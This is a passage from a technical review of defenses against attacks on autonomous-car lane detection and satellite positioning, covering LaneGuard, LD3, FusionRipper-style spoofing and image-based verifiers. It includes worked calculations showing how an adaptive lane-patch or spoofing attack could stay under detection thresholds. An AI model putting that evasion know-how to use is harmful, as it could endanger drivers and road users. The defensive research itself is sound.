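The normal drives, like the attacks, came from a public dataset. *A Commute in Data* (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018) describes it as 2,019 one-minute recordings from a 20-kilometer section of Highway 280 in California, made with a Honda Civic and a Toyota RAV4. Sato and colleagues cut the recordings into five-second clips and kept 11,558 of the 30,565 clips. They used OpenStreetMap to calculate δ for the first second of each. LaneGuard wrongly flagged 12% of frames at the threshold from the attack test.

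At 20 frames a second, the system would flag an average of 2.4 frames every second. Neighboring frames tend to be flagged together, so the driver would hear fewer separate alarms than that, but they would still sound for a total of about seven minutes in every hour of driving. Attacks are rare or absent on ordinary roads, so almost all of these alarms would be false.

The rate could well be higher in real use, because the clips were relatively easy. The team dropped every clip in which the car went slower than 45 km/h or in which a path calculated from the detected lanes ended up a meter or more from where the human had driven. The second filter was meant to remove lane changes and turns at junctions, when lane centering would not normally be steering, but it also removed clips in which the detector got the lane wrong. A deployed check would still run during those errors, which include the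 accidental false lanes it might usefully catch. The test therefore doesn't measure how LaneGuard handles a misleading shadow or an old road marking.

Another limit is that all 11,558 clips came from repeated drives along the same short, 20-kilometer stretch of road, so they contain far less variety than the same number of clips from different roads would. If OpenStreetMap were badly off along 2.4 of those kilometers, every pass would set off the alarm there and nowhere else, and the rate would be 12%. A carmaker could correct the map or switch off the check there. Errors scattered at random would be much harder to deal with. A breakdown of the false alarms by location would distinguish the two cases, but Sato and colleagues report only the overall rate.

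Some of the counts are also inconsistent. Cutting 2,019 minutes into separate five-second clips gives 24,228 clips, not 30,565, so the clips may overlap. The team first says that it tested 231,160 frames, or 20 per clip, but its results chart covers 57,790, or five per clip. Neither discrepancy necessarily changes the 12% figure, but both make it harder to check.

### Errors along the road and errors of heading

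Sato and colleagues found two common causes of the false alarms, both more or less predicted in the road-patch study. In one example, the software matched the car's position to the wrong point on the route, so the route began to curve left about 100 meters before the real road did. A five-meter error in the satellite position is much too small to explain this mismatch, so the matching procedure or the map itself probably contributed. The sideways shift does not help here because the error is along the road rather than across it.

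In the other example, the car was pointing slightly left of the road's direction. The detected lane looked correct, and the team judged it more accurate than the map route. Drivers and steering systems make small corrections all the time, so a check based on the car pointing exactly along the road will often be a little wrong.

Measuring heading more accurately looks like the most promising fix. Schäfer and colleagues combined satellite signals, motion sensor data and camera images after the drives, and estimated the resulting heading error at 0.25 degrees. Over 20 meters, an error of that size adds less than 1 m² to δ. LaneGuard's designers deliberately assumed that a car would not have an accurate heading, but they suggest using the motion sensors that production cars already have for stability control. If the car also uses its camera to estimate heading, it should leave the detected lanes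 out of the estimate.

Combining several recent frames did not improve on using a single frame, whether the team took the mean, median, minimum or maximum of δ over the window. Taking the minimum, which requires the area to stay high throughout the window, removed a few false alarms but missed many more attacks. It would have worked very well if the errors in each frame were independent, since five wrongly flagged frames in a row would occur only about twice in 100,000 tries (0.12⁵). The errors therefore seem to last at least as long as the windows. For example, a route matched to the wrong place stays wrong from one frame to the next. Sato and colleagues add that their smoothing and heading assumption probably make the values in neighboring frames more alike.

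Smoothing the route helped with Google Maps but made little difference with OpenStreetMap. Google Maps returns many closely spaced points that zigzag slightly, perhaps because Google derives them from its users' phones. When the team joined these points without smoothing them, the detection rate fell from 89% to 65%, and the average area in normal driving doubled to 66.2 m². OpenStreetMap has fewer points, drawn mostly by volunteers. Without smoothing, its detection rate rose from 89% to 91%, a difference of two attacks that may mean nothing. The fall with Google Maps is too large to dismiss, and it implies that a carmaker would have to readjust the check whenever it changed its map supplier or the supplier changed how it draws roads.

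### One minute on a highway

The team also ran LaneGuard in a sedan that a person drove along two kilometers of highway at about 120 km/h without changing lanes. OpenPilot's camera device on the windshield sent its detected lanes to a laptop, and LaneGuard compared them with an OpenStreetMap route as they arrived. To simulate an attack, the team added the average shift from the 80 attack scenarios to the detected lane center.

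LaneGuard raised no false alarms. It missed the simulated attack in four frames, never two in a row, so a driver would have received a warning within a tenth of a second. It kept up with the camera's 20 frames a second, but it ran on a laptop with far more computing power than OpenPilot's own device.

The run without false alarms lasted only one minute, covering two kilometers at 120 km/h, so it does not rule out a false alarm rate that would make the system unusable. Even if bursts of false alarms came at random and averaged three a minute, about one minute in twenty would have none. The simulated attack was also easy to catch. Its average area in the earlier test was more than one and a half times the threshold, and the nine attacks that LaneGuard missed in that test were presumably weaker than average. The run does establish that the check works in real time on live position and camera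 data, which the recordings could not show.

### Staying under the threshold

None of the 80 attacks was designed to avoid a map check. The patches were optimized to bend the detected lane, and nothing in the optimization favored a small bend. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack could lead a car out of its lane gradually while keeping δ below the threshold. They argue that a gradual attack takes longer, which gives the driver time to notice and steer back, but they leave the question to future work.

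A rough calculation suggests that the reply fails for the system as they describe it. The calculation is idealized and no one has tested it on a car. A car traveling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 meters per second, moves 0.7 meters sideways in one second if

κ = 2y/(v²t²) = 2 × 0.7 / (33.3² × 1²) ≈ 0.00126 per meter

This is a bend with a radius of about 800 meters. On a straight highway it takes the car almost to the lane line, well within the 2.5 seconds that the road-patch study allows for a driver's reaction. Over 20 meters the bend adds

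κD³/6 = 0.00126 × 20³ / 6 ≈ 1.7 m²

to δ. The average in normal driving is 28.6 m² and the threshold is 89.8 m², so an average frame would have room for an attack 36 times as large.

Following the false lane also turns the car away from the direction of the road. After one second its heading is off by 2.4 degrees, which adds 8.4 m² and brings the total to about 39 m², still less than half the threshold. OpenPilot's cap on steering changes would delay the car by no more than an eighth of a second. The controller and the tires would delay it by more than that, but there are 1.5 seconds to spare. Some frames would set off the alarm anyway, because 12% do so in normal driving, but a driver used to those false alarms would have little reason to take this one seriously.

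Lowering the threshold can't solve the problem while normal driving produces such large areas. An attacker needs only a gentle bend, with a radius of about five kilometers, to move the car the same distance in 2.5 seconds. The bend adds 0.3 m² to the area at first and less than 4 m² by the time the car reaches the line. A check would have to detect that increase when the area in normal driving already averages nearly 29 m².

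The result depends heavily on D, because a bend's contribution grows with the cube of D. If the areas in the table came from a 50-meter window, the 800-meter bend would add 26 m² at first and push an average frame over the threshold after about 0.7 seconds. An attacker could still avoid the alarm with a slightly gentler bend that takes the car to the line in 1.2 seconds. With the same threshold and normal average, the window would have to be roughly 75 meters long for an attack that stays below the threshold to need 2.5 seconds to reach the line. Sato and colleagues' reply would then hold, at least for an attentive driver. But a longer window relies on distant parts of the lane, where the detector is least accurate.

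The attacker faces obstacles too. A patch would have to produce the same gentle bend in every frame as the car approached, and the attacker cannot know exactly how large the errors in the victim's map and position will be. It is an open question whether a printed patch could do this. A false lane made of ordinary stickers or paint would not need such precision, because the attacker sets its shape directly.

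LaneGuard might have missed Tencent's stickers for a different reason. If the Tesla's 5.1-meter swerve followed a smooth S-shape over 20 meters, the area between that path and a straight route is half of 5.1 × 20, or 51 m². Adding the normal average gives 80 m², just below the threshold. A 50-meter window would have caught the swerve easily. Past the crossroads, though, the sideways shift would have hidden the error at any window length.

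### Later work with the same ingredients

LaneGuard still seems to be the only published test of a navigation map as a check against attacks on lane detection. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 combine lanes detected by camera with navigation maps, but for other purposes, and most rely on the camera more than LaneGuard does.

*Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest system, OLRA, which draws a navigation route onto the driver's view of the road. OLRA measures the sideways gap between the route and the detected lane center, as LaneGuard does, but then adjusts the car's estimated position and heading to make the gap as small as possible. In tests on recordings from Boston and Singapore, with simulated satellite positioning errors of up to ten meters in each direction, the route was off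 by 5.78 meters on average. Aligning it with the lanes reduced this to 1.05 meters.

If the detected lane were false, OLRA would partly adjust the car's estimated position to fit it. Its formula also gives less weight to large gaps and to places where the lane and the route point in different directions. That makes sense at a junction, where the painted lane may go straight on while the route turns, but a security check would look for these same mismatches. A car could use both methods if LaneGuard's comparison used a separate position estimate that OLRA had not corrected.

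OLRA's results still help show what limits a map check. When Lin and colleagues replaced the OpenStreetMap route with one based on the car's recorded path, the average error fell only from 1.05 to 0.94 meters, so the shape of the roads in OpenStreetMap was a minor source of error in these tests. Errors along the road persisted until the car had gone around a turn, because straight lane lines look the same at every point. LaneGuard's first kind of false alarm has the same cause, and aligning the lanes would not prevent it before the first bend. Because of gaps in the map, the team could obtain a route for only 124 of 150 scenes. The failures included parking lots and hotel entrances, which matter little for lane centering.

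The accuracy of OpenStreetMap on freeways, where lane centering matters most, varies by detail. *An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap* (2026) compared the map with aerial images and found 20 errors in the number of lanes, but only three ramps that had to be added or deleted. The points where ramps join or leave the freeway were more often slightly out of place. LaneGuard doesn't use lane counts, so errors in them would not affect it. A misplaced exit could, because the mapped route would turn off too early or too late for a driver taking that exit.

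A check that used lane positions would not need LaneGuard's sideways shift. *Odometer-Agnostic Drift Correction Using OpenStreetMap Lane Geometry* (2026) derives lane centerlines from OpenStreetMap and uses them to correct drift in a car's estimated position. In principle, the same centerlines could expose a false lane that runs parallel to the real one. But this would require good lane data and a position estimate accurate to well within a lane's width.

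*NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the navigation map to help detect lanes rather than to cross-check them, an approach called sensor fusion. It feeds OpenStreetMap roads and images from six cameras into a network that draws the surrounding lanes and road edges. Adding the map raised the network's score on a standard accuracy measure from 22.4% to 27.2%. Where the map and the cameras disagree, the network learns to suppress the map as outdated. That is usually right near roadworks but would be wrong during an attack. Monninger and colleagues aligned the map by hand before the main test, so the improvement assumes better positioning than LaneGuard had.

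*Online Navigation Refinement* (2025), which matches navigation maps to the lanes that a car perceives, offers a test method that LaneGuard's evaluation lacked. It deliberately damaged the maps by moving the whole map, distorting individual roads, and removing up to 30% of the roads. Repeating LaneGuard's tests with maps damaged in these ways would show how quickly false alarms increase as the map gets worse, and whether some map errors could hide an attack.

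Pauls, in *Continuous Verification and Safe Localization in Semantic High Definition Maps*, uses a car's sensors to verify a stored HD map up to 180 meters ahead. Pauls treats a mismatch as evidence that the map is out of date, whereas LaneGuard treats it as evidence that the detected lane is false.

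## Checking lane position against satellite, laser and map positioning

LaneGuard has to use a satellite position that can be several meters off. Level 4 cars work out their position to within a few centimeters because their software steers by placing the car on an HD map and keeping it in the middle of the mapped lane. A camera's view of the lane lines can check this position but not replace it, since it shows where the car is within a lane but not which road or lane it is on. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents such a check, called LD3. LD3 uses the detected lane to test the car's map position, whereas LaneGuard uses the map to test the detected lane. Both subtract one source from the other, so LD3's results also give some idea of how well an accurate position could expose a false lane.

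### False satellite signals that take over the position

LD3 is a response to FusionRipper, an attack that Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) presented in *Drift with Devil*. The two studies have the same lead author. FusionRipper used only false satellite signals to push a Level 4 car's estimated position sideways. Many researchers had expected sensor fusion to prevent this. The software in Level 4 cars combines satellite positioning with laser scans matched to a stored map and measurements of the car's own motion.

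The usual method is a Kalman filter, which weights each new reading by its uncertainty. In one dimension, if P is the variance of the current estimate and R is the variance of the new reading, the filter moves the estimate toward the reading by the fraction

K = P / (P + R)

The filter therefore gives a reading more weight when its own estimate is uncertain. It also discards outliers. A common test rejects a reading z if (z − x)²/(P + R) exceeds 3.841, where x is the current estimate. If P + R is 0.01 m², for example, the filter rejects any reading more than 20 centimeters away from the estimate.

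This test usually keeps false satellite positions out, but it compares each reading with the current estimate, not the car's true position. Once false signals have moved the estimate more than 20 centimeters sideways, the filter in this example starts to reject the correct laser positions. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. In *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation* (2025), researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology have since designed other false satellite positions that pass the same test.

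The attacks mainly targeted the localization software of Apollo, the system in Baidu's robotaxis. This software is normally accurate to about five centimeters. Fusion did help. On one recording, 71% of even the best possible attacks moved the estimated position by less than half a meter. But a few moved it by more than two meters, at moments when noise had made the filter's estimate uncertain. An attacker can't predict these moments but can wait for one. On each of six recordings, at least 97% of attacks that could last two minutes shifted the position far enough to put a car off the road. For that result, the team picked the best attack settings for each recording afterward. With settings chosen on other recordings, the average success rate was 84%.

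If the car's estimated position is wrongly shifted to the right, the software steers the car left to correct it. The team showed this in a simulator and did not transmit false signals to a real car, citing cost and the law.

Shen and colleagues suggested lane detection as a short-term safeguard, since the camera image should show when a car leaves its lane. At the time, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras. According to Synced (2021), the team told 29 companies about the problem. Seventeen began to investigate, and one was working on a fix.

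### From two positions to one running sum

LD3 checks the fused position rather than the satellite position alone, because satellite positions are noisy even without an attack. Checking them would require a much looser threshold.

The software first converts both sources into a lateral deviation. For the fused position, the HD map supplies the distance to the nearest lane center. For the camera, the software takes half the lane's width from the map and subtracts the distance to the left lane line, or does the equivalent with the right line. In a lane 3.5 meters wide, a left line 1.45 meters from the middle of the car puts the car 0.30 meters left of center. The software uses only the nearer line because, where a lane splits, the detector tends to place the wrong line too far away.

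The residual r is the difference between the two deviations. LD3 adds up the part of each residual that exceeds an allowance b:

S = max(0, S + |r| − b)

The sum S starts at zero, and an alarm goes off when it passes a threshold τ. Shen and colleagues set b to 0.6 meters and τ to 0.1. If the residual is 0.65 meters in one frame and 0.68 in the next, the first frame raises S to 0.05 and the second adds 0.08, so the total of 0.13 sets off the alarm. A single residual above 0.7 meters also sets it off, while a steady 0.61 meters takes 11 frames, or about half a second at 20 frames a second. Residuals below 0.6 meters bring the sum back down, so brief errors by the detector have no lasting effect.

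Laser scanners also detect lane paint, so a false lane might mislead laser positioning as well as lane detection. To test this, the team erased the lane markings from recorded laser scans or moved them sideways by half a lane. Apollo's average laser positioning error stayed between 6.3 and 6.5 centimeters, and the error of Autoware, an open-source driving system, did not change. Laser positioning is therefore a good second source, because a false lane painted on the road should not affect it.

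LD3 switches off where the map shows no lane lines, as at most junctions. Only 15 of 1,813 FusionRipper attempts reached their goal in such places, so this gap seems to matter little unless the attacker can choose where the attack succeeds. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues later found in *The Ghost Navigator* that false satellite signals have more influence while a car is accelerating, including out of a turn. Under the same added errors, their attack put the position off the road in 82% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper, and its timing varied much less. They also made a slow test vehicle hit a curb by feeding it false positions in software.

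The attack took 16.6 seconds on average, longer than it takes to cross most junctions, so LD3 would often be back on before the attack ended. LD3 could still miss the error if the position has shifted by a whole lane width by the time the markings resume, because both deviations are measured from the nearest lane center and the residual would be zero.

### Stopping without knowing which source is wrong

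A Level 4 car has no driver to take over after an alarm. Pulling over would require an accurate position, which the car may no longer have. The detected lane would be simple to follow but might itself be false. LD3 therefore brakes at 4 m/s² and tries to stop in its current lane, which also leaves an attacker little time to push the car further off course.

Braking alone is not enough, because stopping from 27 meters per second takes almost seven seconds and more than 90 meters. On one highway recording, more than 75% of attacks still succeeded when the car braked immediately but kept steering by the false position.

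During the stop, LD3 steers by a blend of both sources and gives less weight to whichever has recently placed the car further from the lane center. It adds up the size of each source's deviations over a fixed window, then divides each sum by the geometric mean of the two sums to get that source's uncertainty. If the sums are 8 for the fused position and 2 for the detected lane, the geometric mean is √(8 × 2) = 4, and the uncertainties are 8/4 = 2 and 2/4 = 0.5. If we leave out the Kalman filter's previous estimate, the filter then gives the detected lane about four times the weight of the fused position. The full formula also includes each source's own uncertainty estimate, but an attacker might be able to influence that.

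The method assumes that the false source reports the larger deviation, but a slow attack could break this assumption. Until the alarm, the controller steers to keep the fused position near the lane center, even as the car itself drifts. Suppose the fused position is 0.05 meters left of center and the lane detector correctly puts the car 0.60 meters to the right. The residual of 0.65 meters soon triggers an alarm, but the blend then gives the false position about 12 times the weight of the correct lane, so the car might stop well off center. A sudden increase in the error would not give the attacker this advantage, because the fused position would jump before the car could respond. Shen and colleagues tested the stop only against position errors that grew quickly.

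### Replaying 562 attacks

The main test replayed recordings from South Korean roads and added FusionRipper's effect in software. LD3 detected all 562 attacks and raised no false alarms in normal driving, apparently counted per trace. When the alarm was raised, cars had deviated by less than half a meter on average in every recording. Four cars briefly crossed the lane line while stopping, but all 562 came to rest inside their lanes.

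All 562 traces come from only four recorded drives, with attacks starting at one moment after another, so many of them cover nearly the same stretch of road. False alarms were also impossible on those recordings. The team found that the two sources always differed by less than 0.6 meters in normal driving and then set the allowance to 0.6 meters, so the sum could not rise above zero.

The 344 traces from local roads provide little information about steering during the stop, because the cars were moving at only 3.8 meters per second on average when the alarm came and stopped in less than a second. The 218 highway traces were a harder test.

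The replays also seem to count the position error twice. In a moving car, the lane detector measures the true deviation p and the fused position gives p + e, where e is the error, so the residual is e. The recorded cars had not responded to any attack, so the team modeled the response by moving the fused position by e one way and the detected lane by e the other way, which makes the residual 2e. Their published example fits this reading, because the alarm came at a deviation of 0.36 meters, and twice that is 0.72, just over the 0.7 needed for an alarm in one frame. If so, a real car would get its alarm at roughly twice that position error, close to the 0.7 meters at which the highway cars touched the lane line. How far the car had moved by then would depend on how quickly it followed the false position.

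A separate night drive of about 25 kilometers gave the same perfect scores on 98 attacked and 98 normal segments. It added new roads and darkness, but it was short. If false alarms came at random once every eight kilometers, a drive of this length would still have none about one time in twenty, yet a robotaxi that stopped in traffic that often would be unusable.

For comparison, Shen and colleagues tested SAVIOR, a method developed for drones and small ground robots. It predicts a vehicle's position from its steering and throttle commands and compares the prediction with the satellite position. On the same recordings, it did only slightly better than guessing. On a winding local road, the motion model's predictions were off by more than a meter after one second, an error about as large as the deviations SAVIOR was supposed to detect. The comparison somewhat favors LD3, because SAVIOR checked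 the noisy satellite position while LD3 checked the more accurate fused position.

Measured motion may work better than motion predicted from commands. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares satellite positions with readings from a car's own sensors and reports accuracies of 98 to almost 100%. Its simulated attacks included false turns, false stops and small offsets. When most of the data is normal, a detector can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms.

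### A simulator and a chassis in a parking lot

In the simulator, the car's steering changed what its camera recorded next, so these closed-loop tests did not rely on the assumption behind the replays. The team ran Apollo ten times in each setting and added the same fast-growing position error every time. LD3 detected every attack and raised no false alarms in the normal runs.

| Road and top speed | Deviation that touches the line | Largest deviation with LD3 | With alarm and braking only | With no defense |
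|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 20 m/s | 0.83 m | 0.47 m | 1.69 m | 7.94 m |
| Straight, 27 m/s | 0.83 m | 0.69 m | 1.64 m | 7.93 m |
| San Francisco, straight, 18 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.67 m | 1.02 m | 1.84 m |
| San Francisco, curved, 16 m/s | 0.75 m | 0.43 m | 0.90 m | 0.97 m |

The figures are averages of each run's largest deviation. On the San Francisco roads, the cars without LD3's steering hit curbs, dividers, trees or barriers, which limited their deviations. With LD3, every car stopped in its lane. But the largest deviations on the straight San Francisco road had a standard deviation of 0.23 meters, so a few of those cars may have touched the line before stopping. The simulator supplied perfect positions before the team added the error, so the runs can't show how often ordinary localization noise would cause a false alarm.

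The physical test used a bare driving platform, 2.7 meters long and 1.5 meters wide, which Shen and colleagues compare in size to the chassis of a Toyota Prius. It ran Autoware in a 3.5-meter-wide marked lane in a parking lot. With LD3, the largest deviation under attack averaged 0.27 meters at 2 meters per second and 0.36 meters at 4 meters per second, over three runs at each speed. The platform stopped within 0.1 meters of the lane center. Without LD3, it drifted more than two meters before someone pressed the emergency button.

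The team took the lane's position from the map and the platform's unaltered localization instead of a camera, because Autoware's lane detector marks lane lines only as pixels in the image. The residual therefore equaled the error the team had added, and an alarm was certain once it passed 0.7 meters. The test shows that the stopping maneuver works on real hardware at low speed, but it did not evaluate detection with a real lane detector.

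The two versions of the paper differ on how far the platform had moved when the alarm came. The extended version gives 0.02 and 0.07 meters. In the conference version, Shen and colleagues give about 0.5 meters, which can't be right for the platform itself if the largest deviation after the alarm averaged only 0.36 meters.

### Attacks that take the check into account

An adaptive attacker targeting the position could try to keep the residual just below the alarm level. Shen and colleagues calculate that the most such an attack could achieve in one frame is b + τ, or 0.7 meters. The limit would rise if the lane detector erred in the attacker's favor at that moment. On the worst highway recording, it reached 0.99 meters with an average detector error and 1.29 meters with an unusually large one. They consider this attack unrealistic because the attacker would have to know when such errors occur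 and control the car's position instantly.

The limits are also momentary. A constant residual above 0.6 meters eventually triggers the alarm, and a car can't move far sideways within a single frame. Lasting detector errors are more worrying. If the detector were off by the average 0.29 meters along a whole stretch of that highway, an attack could hold the car 0.89 meters from the center without an alarm. This is well short of the 1.9 meters needed to leave the road, but it puts the car almost 20 centimeters over the lane line.

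The team then attacked the lane detector instead, using the road patches of Sato and colleagues. They averaged the false lanes from 40 patch attacks and fed the result into LD3 during the stop. The car moved at most 0.08 meters from the center on average. The averaging probably made this attack weaker than the strongest individual patches.

This result does not apply to cars that steer by the detected lane. An LD3 car follows its map position, so a false lane has no effect on its steering until the alarm. The car then steers by a blend of the detected lane and its position until it stops. A lane-centering car follows the false lane from the first frame, and the patches took OpenPilot out of its lane in more than 97.5% of the original tests. Most Level 2 cars also lack an accurate position to blend with the detected lane.

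A false lane could still stop an LD3 car for no reason. The patch test began with a residual large enough to trigger an alarm, so every run ended in a needless stop. An attacker trying to block robotaxis would need only a false lane line about 0.7 meters from the real one. Old markings left after roadworks might have the same effect. Shen and colleagues argue that stopping in lane is an accepted fallback and should not cause a collision if the vehicle behind keeps a safe distance. But in their earlier FusionRipper study, they listed stopping in the middle of a highway lane among the unsafe outcomes of an attack.

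An attack on lane detection and positioning at once could make them agree and defeat the check. The LD3 team acknowledges this but considers it very hard. Known lane attacks put a pattern at a fixed place on the road, and an attacker using FusionRipper can't tell in advance where the attack on positioning will succeed. Researchers have fooled a camera and a laser scanner with a single object, but that object hid an obstacle rather than shifting the detected lane. The LD3 team's argument has weakened since 2023 because the attack by Zhang and colleagues is more predictable. Nobody seems to have demonstrated the combined attack.

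### The same comparison in a lane-centering car

A Level 2 car with an HD map and accurate localization could run LD3's comparison in reverse to catch false lanes, but with the same settings, the alarm would come too late. LD3 compares only the car's current sideways position and ignores the shape of the lane ahead. If a false lane starts on the real one and bends gently away, the car follows it and stays centered in it, so the residual grows only as fast as the car leaves its real lane.

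At 30 meters per second, a car following the two-kilometer bend from the earlier example moves 0.7 meters sideways in 1.76 seconds and reaches the highway lane line, at 0.735 meters, in 1.81 seconds. The driver would get about 0.05 seconds of warning, or slightly more if the sum had already built up. On a narrow local road, with only 0.285 meters to spare, the car would cross the line long before the alarm. The 0.6-meter allowance works for LD3 because its car does not follow the detected lane. A lane-centering car would need a smaller allowance or have to compare the lane's shape further ahead, as LaneGuard does, but with an accurate position and heading.

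### Driving on instead of stopping

Research on false satellite signals has moved toward software that compares the satellite position with data from other sensors, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026). In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same comparison as LD3 but respond differently. They consider stopping in lane only a partial solution because it leaves the car's other sensors unused.

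One system measures the distance to a lane line twice, once with the camera and once from the satellite position and an HD map. A neural network learns how the difference between the two measurements changes in normal driving and predicts its next values. If the actual difference is too far from the prediction, the system raises an alarm. The car then stops using satellite positioning and calculates its position from the camera, the map and its motion sensors.

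Chen and colleagues also tested a running sum like LD3's. Against a gradually growing position error, it caught 85% of the attacked data, and 73% of its alarms were correct. The neural network caught 90%, with 98% of its alarms correct, and raised the alarm after 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.9 for the running sum. They do not report a false positive rate. The running sum did far worse here than in LD3's tests, probably in part because they applied it to the satellite position, which is noisier than a fused one. LD3's perfect scores seem to depend as much on its accurate position estimate as on its detector.

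Switching to the other sensors reduced the average error in the car's estimated position under attack from 4.79 to 0.36 meters in a driving simulator and from 2.91 to 0.31 meters on real recordings. (The 0.31-meter figure combines errors in two directions but is slightly smaller than the error reported for one of them, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.) In the simulator, most of the remaining error was along the road, where it does less harm to lane keeping. The team did not report whether a car steering by the estimated position stayed in its lane.

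The larger problem is that the system treats every disagreement as an attack on satellite positioning. If the lane is false and the position correct, the alarm still goes off, and the car then discards the correct position and calculates a new position from the false lane.

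## Image tests of other visual evidence from the camera

Checks that use only the camera image need neither a map nor an accurate position, but they rely on the same camera as the lane detector. Researchers have mostly tested these checks on image collections, which allow thousands of trials but involve no steering.

### The pixels under each line

Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, put a second, much smaller network behind the lane detector. The detector proposes lane lines, and the small network classifies each one as real or false in three steps:

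1. The software fits a cubic curve through the points of the proposed line.
2. At each point on the curve, it cuts out a short row of pixels running across the line, then stacks the rows into a straight strip of 128 by 40 pixels.
3. A network with two convolutional layers and one linear layer classifies the strip.

Straightening removes bends and perspective, so nearly every real lane line becomes a bright stripe, solid or dashed, down the middle of the strip. To make false examples for training, the team drew curves that start on a real line and then veer away from it. In effect, the network learns to detect whether there is paint under the line, with no information about where the line leads. This makes it suited to catching attacks that cause a detector to report a line across bare asphalt. A continuous false line made of paint or tape would probably pass, as would an old marking left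 after roadworks.

The team tested the method with the LaneNet detector on TuSimple, a public set of highway images with 2,782 test scenes. In the "bounded" attack, every pixel could change by up to 3% of the brightness range, as if someone had tampered with the digital image. In the patch attacks, pixels within a small square could change by any amount. The square either stayed the same size, like a sticker on the lens, or shrank with distance, like a patch about three feet wide on the road. The adaptive versions were also designed to fool the second network.

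| Attack | Detection rate | Real lines wrongly flagged | Detection rate if only 1% of real lines are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 96.1% | 4.0% | 84.0% |
| Bounded, adaptive | 90.2% | 4.3% | 50.4% |
| Lens patch | 99.5% | 3.9% | Not reported |
| Lens patch, adaptive | 99.5% | 4.2% | 92.9% |
| Road patch | 98.3% | 5.3% | Not reported |
| Road patch, adaptive | 97.7% | 4.5% | 90.1% |

These rates are per line, and lane centering uses two lines per frame. If 5% of real lines were flagged independently, about 10% of frames would contain a flagged line, which is about two flagged frames per second. At the 1% setting, a frame would still be flagged about every two and a half seconds, and half of the false lines from the adaptive bounded attack would get through.

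The patch results are probably too favorable. The patches changed the detector's output only immediately around them, so they rarely produced the lane the attacker wanted. To get stable results, Xu and colleagues cut the strip along the attacker's intended curve instead of the line the detector reported. Where that curve extended beyond the patch, the strip contained unaltered road, which should be easy to reject. The patches were also far smaller than the lane-wide ones that Sato and colleagues used against OpenPilot.

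The adaptive attack had a weakness too. It first fooled the detector and then altered the pixels under the false line to fool the second network, without measuring how the second change affected the first. Repeating the two steps up to four times helped the defense, which then missed 4.4% of false lines instead of 9.8%. The team suggests that repetition may have strengthened the attack on the detector but weakened the attack on the second network by more. An attack that optimized both aims together might do considerably better, but the team left that to future work.

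The check takes only about three milliseconds per frame and slowed the system from 29.8 to 27 frames a second, or roughly 10%. It works without retraining the lane detector. But it can only check lane lines, and newer versions of openpilot steer by a predicted path. The method could not check that path directly, because there is normally no paint along the middle of a lane.

### Light, surface, context and depth

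GhostBusters, the countermeasure to projected images by Nassi and colleagues, also places small networks behind a detector. There are four, and each receives different evidence about a detected traffic sign:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, to determine whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network receives the sign in full color, which may reveal bricks or leaves behind a projection.
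- The light network receives only the brightness, because a projected sign is usually brighter than a real one.
- The depth network receives the apparent motion between frames, since near and far things move differently in the image as the car drives.

A fifth network combines the four networks' internal results, not just their final outputs. The first version, described in the abstract listed by IACR, used context, surface and light but not depth. Nassi and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.4% with no false positives when all four are used. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%.

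The tests used traffic signs and included no lane markings. The team filmed real signs while driving through city streets at night, and false ones while driving past signs projected onto nine surfaces. They kept 5,108 images for testing and set the threshold so that it flagged no real sign. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, flagging none of them would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about one in 1,700 signs.

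The system would lose much of its evidence if it were used on lane lines. Depth would not help, because real paint is flat too. The context network would not help much either, because lane lines belong on roads. Asphalt texture might show through a projection more than through paint, and the projected light might have an unusual color or brightness, although reflective paint is also bright in headlights. A retrained version could plausibly catch projected lines like those that led a Tesla across a yellow line, but it would be a poor defense against white stickers in daylight, which reflect the sun much as paint does.

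### Agreement between tasks, cameras and frames

A system can also compare two interpretations of the same scene. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, used an object detector, which draws boxes around things, and a segmentation network, which outlines their exact shapes. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and have the same label. If the networks find N₁ and N₂ objects and M of them match, the score is

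C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

With ten boxes, eight outlines and six matches, the score C is 0.67. A score below a set threshold raises an alarm. For one pair of networks, C averaged 0.91 on normal images and 0.1 or less when an attack targeted either network alone.

The team tested 30 pairs on 1,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K, with and without digital noise designed to cause errors. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The best pairs reached an AUC of 99.9%. An adaptive attack meant to make both networks wrong in the same way raised the average score to 0.52, but the AUC was still 95%.

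A detector with an AUC of 95% can still miss many false lines at the low false positive rates a car needs. Against the adaptive bounded attack, the lane verifier had an AUC of 97.1% but missed half of the false lines when it could flag only 1% of real ones.

The best pairs had similar internal designs, which seems to contradict the usual advice to keep a check separate from what it checks. According to Chen and colleagues, the noise transferred between similar networks but made them report different false objects, so their outputs disagreed. This may not hold for lanes. An image full of cars and pedestrians gives two networks many chances to disagree, and most of the attacks weren't designed to keep the errors consistent. A false lane is a single, orderly error, and two similar networks could well report the same one.

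The test did not include lanes. A version for lane centering could compare the detected lines with a segmentation of the road surface and raise an alarm if a line left the road or curved differently from the road's edge. It would need a new score, since counting matched objects makes little sense for two lane lines. Chen and colleagues leave other pairs of tasks to future work.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compare images instead of detected objects. Their network takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments and learns how they normally fit together. They trained and tested it in a driving simulator against blur caused by sound waves, colored strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital noise that creates ghost objects. On 4,450 samples from a route not used for training, it identified every attack and raised no false alarms.

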